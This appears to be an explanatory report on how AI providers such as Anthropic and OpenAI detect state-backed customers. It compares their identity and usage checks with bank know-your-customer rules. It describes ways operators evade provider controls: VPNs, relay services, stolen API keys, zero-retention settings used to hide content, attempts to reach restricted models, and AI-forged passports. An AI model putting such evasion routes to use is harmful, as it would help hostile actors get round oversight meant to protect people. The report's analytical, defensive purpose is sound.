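# Detecting state-backed customers of AI providers through identity and usage signals

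## Who state-backed customers are and what a provider can see of them

A state-backed customer of an AI provider is a person or group that uses a commercial AI model while working for a government, under its direction or with its support. This includes contractors as well as officials. Providers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access over the internet to people they never meet. State-backed customers usually hide who or where they are, or use somebody else's account. A provider has to identify them from what it knows about a customer and what that customer asks the model to do.

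Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is one of the fullest public lists of state-backed customers, covering activity the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the actors are suspected state espionage groups, including a Russian one whose work matches public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Others are state propaganda institutions, such as the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization under Iran's culture ministry. The list also includes commercial spyware vendors. One account, run by or for the firm S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, was being used to build a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The remaining actors are criminals and lone individuals with no known state behind them, such as the French-speaking hacktivist who broke into the systems of European political parties.

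Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse, so they do not show how common state-backed customers are. Anthropic also made the attributions itself, although outsiders had found some of the operators first. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product using a leaked brochure, and a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

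### Officials, contractors and freelancers

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about which person, organisation or state is behind an activity. Technical sophistication used to help with attribution because only well-funded services could run large operations. Anthropic now considers it an unreliable guide because AI lets a single hacktivist run a campaign that once took a team.

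Some customers are plainly part of the state. A local state security bureau in China used Claude to write daily briefings on overseas dissidents, then wrote up the method as a manual. Others are harder to classify. Another operation in China produced briefings that recommended enforcement measures only a government could carry out, yet Anthropic judged with medium confidence that a contractor was doing the work for government clients. In a third case, the operator tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria, looking for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Pressure through relatives works only with the help of China's domestic security services, which suggests a state operator, but the same person also drafted bids to sell surveillance platforms to government bureaus, as a vendor would. Anthropic concluded with low confidence that the operator was a contractor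 for state security.

Other customers have looser ties to a government, which hires them or may have paid them. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, designed a system for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. A group in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones and claimed funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify the claim and judged the group to be freelancers because eight of its nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites whose output often favoured the Congolese government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the agency.

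The words "with its support" in the definition also cover many harmless people, such as scientists on state grants. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Showing that a customer is state-backed therefore does not show that the customer is doing anything dangerous.

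### Location, ownership and direction

Providers and commentators often conflate three questions about a customer: whether it is in an unsupported region (a country or territory where the provider does not offer its service), whether its owner is based in one, and whether a state directs what it does.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access by location. OpenAI publishes a list of the places where it offers its service to software developers, and anywhere not on the list is unsupported. Anthropic's unsupported countries include China, Russia and Iran. In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership rule after finding that Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes the rule, which bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region,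 wherever it operates. This includes any firm more than 50 percent owned, directly or through other firms, by companies headquartered in such regions.

Neither rule asks about direction by a state. Three invented customers show how far the answers can come apart:

| Customer | In an unsupported region? | Owner in an unsupported region? | Directed by a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Danish student spending a term in Shanghai | Yes | No | No |
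| A bookkeeping-software firm in Singapore, 80 percent of it in the hands of a Shenzhen company | No | Yes | No |
| A self-employed analyst in Lisbon who compiles files on exiles for a foreign security ministry | No | No | Yes |

Only the analyst is state-backed, yet she passes both checks that a provider can write as rules. The student and the software firm each fail one. Real cases follow the same pattern. The studio behind a network of fraudulent dating apps operated from China, in breach of Anthropic's regional rules, but Anthropic treats the case as fraud and does not mention a state.

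Anthropic defends the ownership rule by arguing that the second question bears on the third. It says the law in countries like China can compel a company to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer and wherever they work. This is a reason to worry about what the Singapore firm might one day have to do, but it isn't evidence that anyone has asked the firm to do it. An ownership check measures exposure to a state's demands, so a provider that reports its results as a count of state-backed customers will overstate the number.

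### Why providers look

The most immediate reason for providers to check on their customers is contractual, because their terms restrict who may use their services and how, and these restrictions have little effect without checks. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to follow its usage policy and its policy on supported regions. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend an account for using its services from an unsupported country or offering access there.

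The law can require a provider to cut off access at short notice. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off every user of two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, suggested that companies identify which of their internal tools called the models and consider disabling those tools until the companies had confirmed lawful access.

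Security is the reason most closely tied to state direction, since a provider does not want its model used to plan an intrusion or to sort dissidents by how easily the police could pressure them. The last reason, distillation, is commercial as well as strategic. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is a standard technique when the source model's owner agrees. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, and attributes recent campaigns of that kind to seven labs in China. Security and competition are hard to separate here, because the 2025 announcement of the ownership rule cites military and intelligence uses as well as the risk that rivals could use distillation to compete with American companies.

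### Identity signals and usage signals

Providers have two kinds of evidence about a customer. Identity signals, such as a document, a payment card, a network address, a device, or the owner of a company, help show who or where the customer is. Usage signals come from what the customer does with the model, including the content, timing and volume of requests and the tools involved. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks use both. The term comes from banking and refers to the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is and then monitoring whether their activity fits that identity.

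The two kinds of signal can contradict each other, and the contradiction is often useful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, although Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably on the mainland. Language and working hours also fit millions of innocent people, so they can indicate a user's probable location but not who employs them.

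Any such check will also produce false positives, which are legitimate customers whom the provider wrongly flags as prohibited. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* describes a mild form, in which some users in supported countries get an unsupported-country error, for example after a trip abroad.

### What each way in reveals

How much of this evidence a provider holds depends on how the customer reaches the model. A consumer account on the provider's own website reveals the most. The provider has the email address, any phone number or payment details it asks for, the network address of each visit and the conversations themselves. Customers can falsify nearly all of the account and network details. The Iranian propaganda staff in Anthropic's cases registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran,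 but they repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversation. The provider does not see what customers do afterwards. The Malian surveillance platform runs on the client's own machines with other models, and closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

Software reaches a model through an application programming interface, or API. The developer gets an API key, a secret string that gives a program access to the model and links its use to the developer's account for billing. The provider knows the account holder and can see the requests, but the people typing may be the account holder's customers, whom the provider doesn't know. The provider may also be unable to see the purpose of the requests. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the money it was making. Some business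 customers also have zero data retention, meaning nobody stores the prompts after the model has answered. One platform that served virologists at civilian and military institutions in unsupported regions used such a service to hide its content from Anthropic.

Cloud marketplaces put a second company between the customer and the model's maker, and what each company can see varies by marketplace. Anthropic sees very little on Amazon Bedrock, the marketplace of Amazon's cloud business AWS. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic staff have no access to the machines running the model, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* said that Anthropic also had no access to customers' content on Google's marketplace.

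Anthropic tried to change this in June 2026 by requiring Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack. Customers in regulated industries objected, since many had chosen Bedrock because the model's maker could not see their data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now holds Fable traffic for up to 30 days instead and passes none of it to Anthropic, while it keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. AWS staff may review Fable traffic that automated filters flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic's investigators, who track state groups across Claude accounts, therefore do not see this traffic.

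Bedrock's identity checks are light. AWS's *Request access to models* describes a one-time form for Anthropic's models that asks for a company name, website, industry, intended users and intended use. An individual without a company site can give a GitHub profile. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, and customers on its newer connection point, bedrock-mantle, do not have to fill it in. Anthropic can ask for more, because the terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* require customers to cooperate with its reasonable requests to verify who they are. AWS may also tell a model's maker about a customer's use, excluding the content, according to a copy of its terms on the tracking site ConductAtlas. But Anthropic sees so little about Bedrock customers that it will rarely have grounds to question one rather than another.

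On Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data, while customers can sign in and manage access through Microsoft's systems, according to Microsoft. Automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff (InfoQ, 2026). The evidence on one customer can therefore be split between two companies, with the sign-in records at Microsoft and the conversations at Anthropic. OpenAI's models on Foundry are handled more like models on Bedrock, and Microsoft promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or outputs.

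A reseller or relay service passes its customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The provider sees the relay's details and all of its customers' requests mixed together. One account that Anthropic investigated looked like a single user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some end users don't know which model they are using. A user whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military loaded surveillance footage into what the user thought was Kimi, a Chinese model, while Kimi's maker was silently forwarding requests to Claude.

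A stolen API key hides the most from the provider. The account's name, payment history and usual pattern of work belong to a legitimate customer, who also pays the bill, and the thief's requests are mixed in with that customer's own.

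## How banks check their customers, and how often the checks fail

Know-your-customer checks took their present form in banking, where governments use them against money laundering (passing criminal proceeds through accounts and companies until the money looks legitimate). In the United States, the duty to run these checks comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that Congress has since extended several times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office, writes most of the detailed rules. Since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, financial institutions have had to run anti-money-laundering programmes that meet minimum standards, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

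### From account opening to suspicious activity report

A US bank begins by collecting an account applicant's name, date of birth, address and identification number and checking them against documents such as a passport or outside databases such as credit records. If the details match, the bank knows that a person of that name exists and is probably the applicant.

In the next step, customer due diligence, the bank asks about the account's purpose, the customer's business and the expected transactions, and builds a risk profile from the answers. A restaurant, for example, will deposit cash most days and rarely send money abroad. FinCEN introduced this requirement in 2016 to close what it saw as a gap in the existing rules, and the requirement took effect in May 2018, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*.

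The 2016 rule also covers companies, which can hide the people behind them. The bank must identify a company's beneficial owners, meaning every individual who holds 25 percent or more of it, directly or through other firms, plus one person who runs it. Smaller stakes escape. Suppose that the Shenzhen company that owns 80 percent of the invented Singapore software firm has four equal shareholders. Each then holds 20 percent of the Singapore firm, so a US bank need name none of them and can record only a manager. Anthropic's ownership rule, which counts companies' stakes, would catch the same firm. (US sanctions law also counts them, with a threshold of 50 percent.)

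The bank may usually accept the customer's own statement about who owns it. The bank has to verify that the named people exist, but does not have to prove they own the company unless it knows of something that casts doubt on the statement. A front man with a genuine passport can therefore satisfy the rule.

Banks look more closely at riskier customers. A bank that takes on a senior foreign official as a private client has to ask where the client's money came from, and banks take similar care with foreign banks that route their own customers' payments through them. Under this "risk-based approach", banks focus their checks where crime is most likely.

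Banks keep checking customers after the account opens. Software compares transactions with the customer's profile and with known laundering patterns, and analysts review the alerts. The restaurant would trigger an alert if it began receiving large transfers from shipping firms. If the analyst finds no good explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, generally within 30 days and for transactions of $5,000 or more. The bank needs only suspicion to file, and it may keep the account open afterwards.

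The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, since a warning would give a criminal time to move the money. Banks often read this ban on tipping off as a reason to tell customers nothing. In September 2026, FinCEN and four bank regulators corrected that reading in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) that a bank may discuss the underlying transactions, ask where funds came from and tell a customer that it closed an account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a report exists.

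Banks and AI providers see different information about a customer. In the hypothetical case of the Lisbon analyst, her bank would see who pays her for her files on exiles, while her AI provider would see what she writes.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

US banks briefly had the prospect of checking their customers' statements against a government register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most US companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, including foreign-owned ones, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still report, and they name only their non-American owners, according to Morrison Foerster.

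The government also plans to delete the ownership information Americans had already reported, the U.S. Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Several state attorneys general have sued and asked the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds, according to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

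Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but less often. Until February 2026, a bank had to repeat the check every time a company opened another account. It now has to check only when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). The American Bankers Association strongly supported the change, according to its magazine's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026).

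On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask beneficial owners about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. In *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), WilmerHale welcomes the relief, arguing that collecting the same information repeatedly has little value. It warns banks to be careful with the immigration questions, because a later administration or state authorities may scrutinise their reasons for asking.

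A broader reform, proposed in April 2026, would change how regulators judge banks. Once a bank has properly set up its programme, regulators could bring certain actions over how it runs the programme only for the most serious deficiencies, according to a FinCEN summary (2026). The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July. FinCEN also accepts that a programme can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction, according to *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry. That standard is realistic, but it makes it more important to know how much the checks detect.

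### Posing as the risky customer

The failure rate of these checks is hard to measure because a launderer who gets past them leaves no record of having done so. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers. Around 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries. These firms set up companies for clients, including shell companies, which have no business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose standards more than 180 countries have accepted, expects the authorities to be able to trace such companies to their real owners, which in practice requires somebody to ask the customer for proof of identity.

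The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants, who each wanted a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers assigned different versions to providers at random, so that differences in the answers would reflect differences between the emails. In the placebo version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the legal penalties for skipping the identity check, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

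Of all the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. The results for the international sample, in rounded percentages of the emails sent, show how little the customer's profile mattered:

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified photo ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 45 | 11 | 19 | 16 | 9 |
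| Corruption | 429 | 54 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 50 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 8 |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 50 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 6 |

Providers demanded certified identification less often from the procurement consultant than from the Swede, although a risk-based approach would have led them to demand it more often. They offered the two an anonymous company at the same rate. Fewer providers replied to the terrorism profile, and fewer offered it an anonymous company. Mentioning penalties did not make providers more careful. When offered extra money, providers demanded certified documents less often, but they did not make more fully anonymous offers.

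In a separate sample of 1,722 American providers, only ten asked for certified identification, and about 41 percent of those that replied asked for no documents. Providers in tax havens did much better than those in rich countries. Findley and colleagues point out that several countries that regulate these providers had near-perfect records, whereas the United States did not license them. Document checks can therefore become routine where an authority supervises the firms that make them. The experiment did not measure whether the firms would have noticed a forged passport, because the researchers never submitted one.

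A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, although countries had tightened their rules since the first and some had opened public registers of beneficial owners. The registers did not verify their entries, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches that led to an offer without any identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while the share that met a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the apparent worsening may not be real.

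In a follow-up experiment, the researchers formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and sought corporate accounts for them. They approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies in how often they engaged with them, offered an account or properly identified the owners. Banks might have been expected to do better than company providers, which are often small firms that no authority inspects. The amount of money the customer promised to bring made just as little difference, so greed is an unlikely explanation. The researchers think it more likely that bank staff follow fixed routines.

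A bank that sounds willing in an email may still reject the customer once it sees the paperwork, so the results are better evidence about the first contact than about the whole procedure. But senior FATF officials have drawn a similar conclusion from their own evaluations. In 2019, David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said of banks' preventive measures: "There's a 100% failure rate". He complained that the work too often becomes a box-ticking exercise.

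### What happens to the reports

US institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports in 2025 on cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must report whether or not anything looks wrong. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) shows that ten filers sent about 48 percent of that fiscal year's 4.6 million SARs, and that fewer than 2,000 of the SARs concerned terrorist financing.

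FinCEN does not say what share of all suspicious activity reports (SARs) investigators follow up. Its figures for five FBI programmes, which cover financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and cartels, link the bureau's subjects to about 20,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025, equal to roughly 0.4 percent of the number filed that year. The share followed up is certainly higher, because 464 agencies can search the data and a report may become useful years after a bank files it.

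In fiscal year 2025, 88.6 percent of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing. Yet only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with such a filing, usually a SAR. So the filings more often help investigators who already have a suspect than point them to a new one. An AI provider's reports on suspicious customers may likewise help most when an agency already has a name to look up.

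### How much criminal money the rules stop

In the best-known estimate of what anti-money-laundering controls achieve, Ronald Pol calculated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1 percent, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021). A United Nations estimate from 2011 put the success rate at 0.2 percent, according to the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz.

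Nobody can count criminal money directly, so the $3 trillion is a rough guess, and the percentage based on it is uncertain too. Pol acknowledges in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the data are poorly validated and the findings cannot be definitive. Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred for the interception rate to reach 10 percent.

The more serious dispute is whether seizures are the right measure. Defenders of the rules say seizure figures leave out the criminals whom the checks deter and the cases that investigators later build from bank records. IRS evidence supports the second point. According to the IRS, teams of investigators who meet in all 94 federal judicial districts to review SARs and other filings seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, and cash reports often serve as evidence at trial.

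Deterrence is harder to demonstrate. Banks filed about 1.3 million reports in fiscal year 2023 that mentioned structuring, which means splitting cash into smaller sums to stay below the reporting threshold. Criminals plainly change their behaviour because of the rules, but structuring is not evidence that the rules prevent crime, because someone who splits a deposit is still laundering the same money, only more slowly.

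In his earlier paper *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol himself called seizure rates an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. A low rate is compatible with strong deterrence or with none, and neither side has good figures for how much crime was deterred. The shell-company experiments are a better guide to the checks themselves because they do not depend on a guess about the total amount of criminal money. They suggest that many firms apply the rules mechanically or not at all.

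### What banks have and AI providers lack

Banks get these modest results with legal and institutional help that AI providers do not have. The first advantage is that banks are legally required to check their customers. A bank that skips the checks risks penalties, and those from FinCEN alone came to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, the largest penalty it had ever imposed on a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes how customer due diligence might carry over to AI companies but notes that no such scheme exists. An AI provider that checks its customers strictly may lose them to one that does not.

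US law also protects a bank from customer lawsuits over a SAR, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It has no equivalent protection specifically for AI providers, so they have to weigh the legal risk each time they report a customer to the government.

Sanctions lists are public and apply to AI companies too, but banks also receive confidential names from the government. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can ask financial institutions through FinCEN whether they hold accounts for people reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN reports that in fiscal year 2025 investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A bank that has a name only needs to search its records, while an AI provider usually has to work out from a customer's behaviour that there is anyone to look for.

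Section 314(b) lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information this way, and over 65,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025 referred to it. Banks also use the same definitions of a beneficial owner and a suspicious transaction, and government examiners inspect how banks apply them. AI providers set their own standards, which can differ even between two sellers of the same model, as Amazon's and Anthropic's do.

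## Checking identity documents for AI accounts

AI providers started asking for identity documents much later than banks did, and they ask far fewer customers for them. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that use its models through the API. Developers who wanted the advanced models had to submit a government-issued identity document from a country where OpenAI offers the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The check followed an announcement that OpenAI would remove certain accounts from China and North Korea.

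OpenAI has since tightened the limit. Its *API Organization Verification* now allows a person to verify only one account or organisation and no longer mentions 90 days. Anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that the original check was probably meant to block malicious developers and those from hostile countries, and to tie each developer to a single client organisation. For some products OpenAI now verifies the business too. It asks for the legal name, address, activities and, in some cases, a registration or tax number, and may compare the answers with official records. Banks ask companies for similar information, but they also ask about beneficial owners, which OpenAI's list omits.

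Anthropic followed with its own identity checks in April 2026. Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses, runs them, and most people can open a Claude account without one. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Signs of abuse are therefore only one possible trigger, and Anthropic has not published a full list. A privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 also covers proof of age. Huxiu's commentary *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026) predicted that automated tasks, in which Claude acts on a user's behalf, would become a common reason to ask for verification.

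Anthropic introduced the checks while Claude was widely used in China despite the company's ban. *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) reported that big technology firms and startups there had been getting round the restrictions. The co-founder of one Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after the announcement, though he did not know why.

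Other sellers ask for less; Amazon's form for Claude on Bedrock, for example, does not ask for an identity document. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* says Anthropic's move might prompt Google and Microsoft to tighten access to their own services.

Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used software to estimate from patterns of use whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. According to Huxiu, an adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can show Persona a document and a selfie, and OpenAI learns only that the user is an adult. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means OpenAI cannot use the check to identify the user.

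### From the prompt to the appeal

Users whom Anthropic asks to verify their identity need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone or computer with a camera. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but refuses photocopies, scans, screenshots and digital identity cards, which are easier to alter or share than physical documents.

She may then have to take a live selfie. Software compares her face with the portrait on the document and runs a "liveness" check for signs that the camera is pointed at a picture, a mask or a recording instead of a person. The whole process usually takes less than five minutes. If it fails because of a blurry photograph or an expired card, she can try again. If she runs out of attempts, she can ask Anthropic to review the case.

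Anthropic may still ban a user who passes the identity check if she created the account in an unsupported location, is under 18, has broken the terms, or has repeatedly violated the usage policy. Some users have reported bans after showing Russian passports, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes mixed experiences among holders of Chinese passports. A banned user can appeal to Anthropic's safeguards team through a form that opens only when she is logged in to the banned account.

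Persona stores the document images and the selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page does not give the period. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, and Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic may share the data in response to valid legal demands, so an investigating authority could in principle obtain the name and face behind an account.

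The results of OpenAI's procedure for organisations are harder to contest. Nobody can manually override them, and OpenAI does not explain individual decisions, although some customers may get a retry or an appeal. The penalty for failing is milder, because an organisation that fails keeps its existing access. OpenAI also occasionally asks users outside this procedure for identity documents on compliance or security grounds, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

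### Vetted access for cyber work

Both companies do more than the basic check when a customer wants help with hacking techniques. A security tester hired to break into a client's network asks a model for much the same things as an intruder, so the provider cannot tell from the request alone which of them is asking. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks for a working exploit for a known software flaw. ChatGPT flags the conversation and directs the user to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

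OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added further tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

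In April 2026 Anthropic began by giving about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. OpenAI was planning at the time to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic chose organisations that secure the world's most critical software, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the arrangement as a head start for defenders.

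Anthropic's wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, now has three tiers, covering Mythos models from version 5.1 and Opus and Sonnet models from version 5.5. Organisations on the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. Individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply only for the Defense Access tier. Applicants must supply details for an identity check, describe their security work and attest to the security controls their tier requires, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

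The customer's description of the work may be more useful than the passport because, like a bank's risk profile, it gives the provider a stated purpose to compare with what the customer later does. The provider can make this comparison only if it can see the customer's requests. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* required members to let Anthropic retain their data, and customers with zero data retention had to set up a separate workspace for this.

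Restricted access also makes targets of the people who have it. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### Whom to check, and when

A provider could instead check every customer's identity at sign-up, as US banks do. It would then have a name for each account even if nothing looked suspicious. If it also allowed only one account per person, an operator would need a new identity to replace each banned account. Forrester expects document checks to deter some hackers and make users' activity easier to track.

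Document checks would mostly burden harmless customers. Forrester's analysts argue that someone who wants a summary of a sports team's strategy does not need a high level of identity assurance. They also expect some users to move to providers without checks or run models on their own machines. State-backed customers can do the same, and a provider that drives them away can no longer see what they are doing.

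If a provider asks for identity documents only when an account looks suspicious, most users never have to supply them. But the provider first has to spot the account by other means, and it may never spot a careful operator. A sudden request for a passport may also alert an operator that the account has attracted attention, and the operator can then abandon it and start again elsewhere. Anthropic's routine checks may make the request less of a warning, because a user who sees it cannot be sure what caused it.

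Providers can also require the check only for particular capabilities, as OpenAI does with its advanced models and both companies do with cyber work. Customers who need the capability have a reason to cooperate, and everybody else can stay anonymous. But a lot of state work needs no special capability. The Chinese security bureau that wrote daily briefings on dissidents needed a model that could summarise and write, which any good model can do.

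In the misuse cases that Anthropic listed in 2026, the operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved a model of the more capable Fable or Mythos class. An identity check required only for that class would have missed every other case. Restricting the strongest models may still be useful, since safeguards on them may have kept some operators away. But the cases suggest that identity checks tied to model capability are better suited to cyber misuse than to propaganda or surveillance, for which a provider must check either every customer or only those it suspects.

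### What a passed check proves

Passing an identity check is evidence that the document looked genuine and that a live face matched its photograph at the time. OpenAI's business verification adds evidence that a company exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it. Neither check shows who later uses the account or who directs the work. One employee can verify an organisation whose API key then serves hundreds of colleagues or customers.

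The hypothetical Lisbon analyst would pass the check with her own passport, and the record would not name the ministry she works for. The same is true of any contractor or freelancer who lives in a supported country and works under a real name. Better forgery detection would not help identify these customers, because their documents are genuine.

Checking identity documents still makes disposable accounts more expensive, and it can help connect them to each other. Persona (2026) recommends searching across all of a company's users for people who submit similar images or have links to known fraud.

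### Forged documents and faces

Customers who cannot pass an identity check with genuine documents may submit forged ones. In *Deepfakes, social engineering and injection attacks on the rise*, the identity company Entrust reports that national identity cards made up 46 percent of the fraudulent documents it recorded worldwide in 2025. Physical counterfeits accounted for 47 percent of document fraud. Digital forgeries accounted for 35 percent, up from an average of 29 percent between 2022 and 2024. Entrust attributes the greater sophistication of digital forgeries to AI tools that anyone can get online.

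Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that some people in Chinese-language forums discuss using AI-made documents to get into Claude, while others criticise the quality of the images and warn that the services selling them may be collecting customers' photographs.

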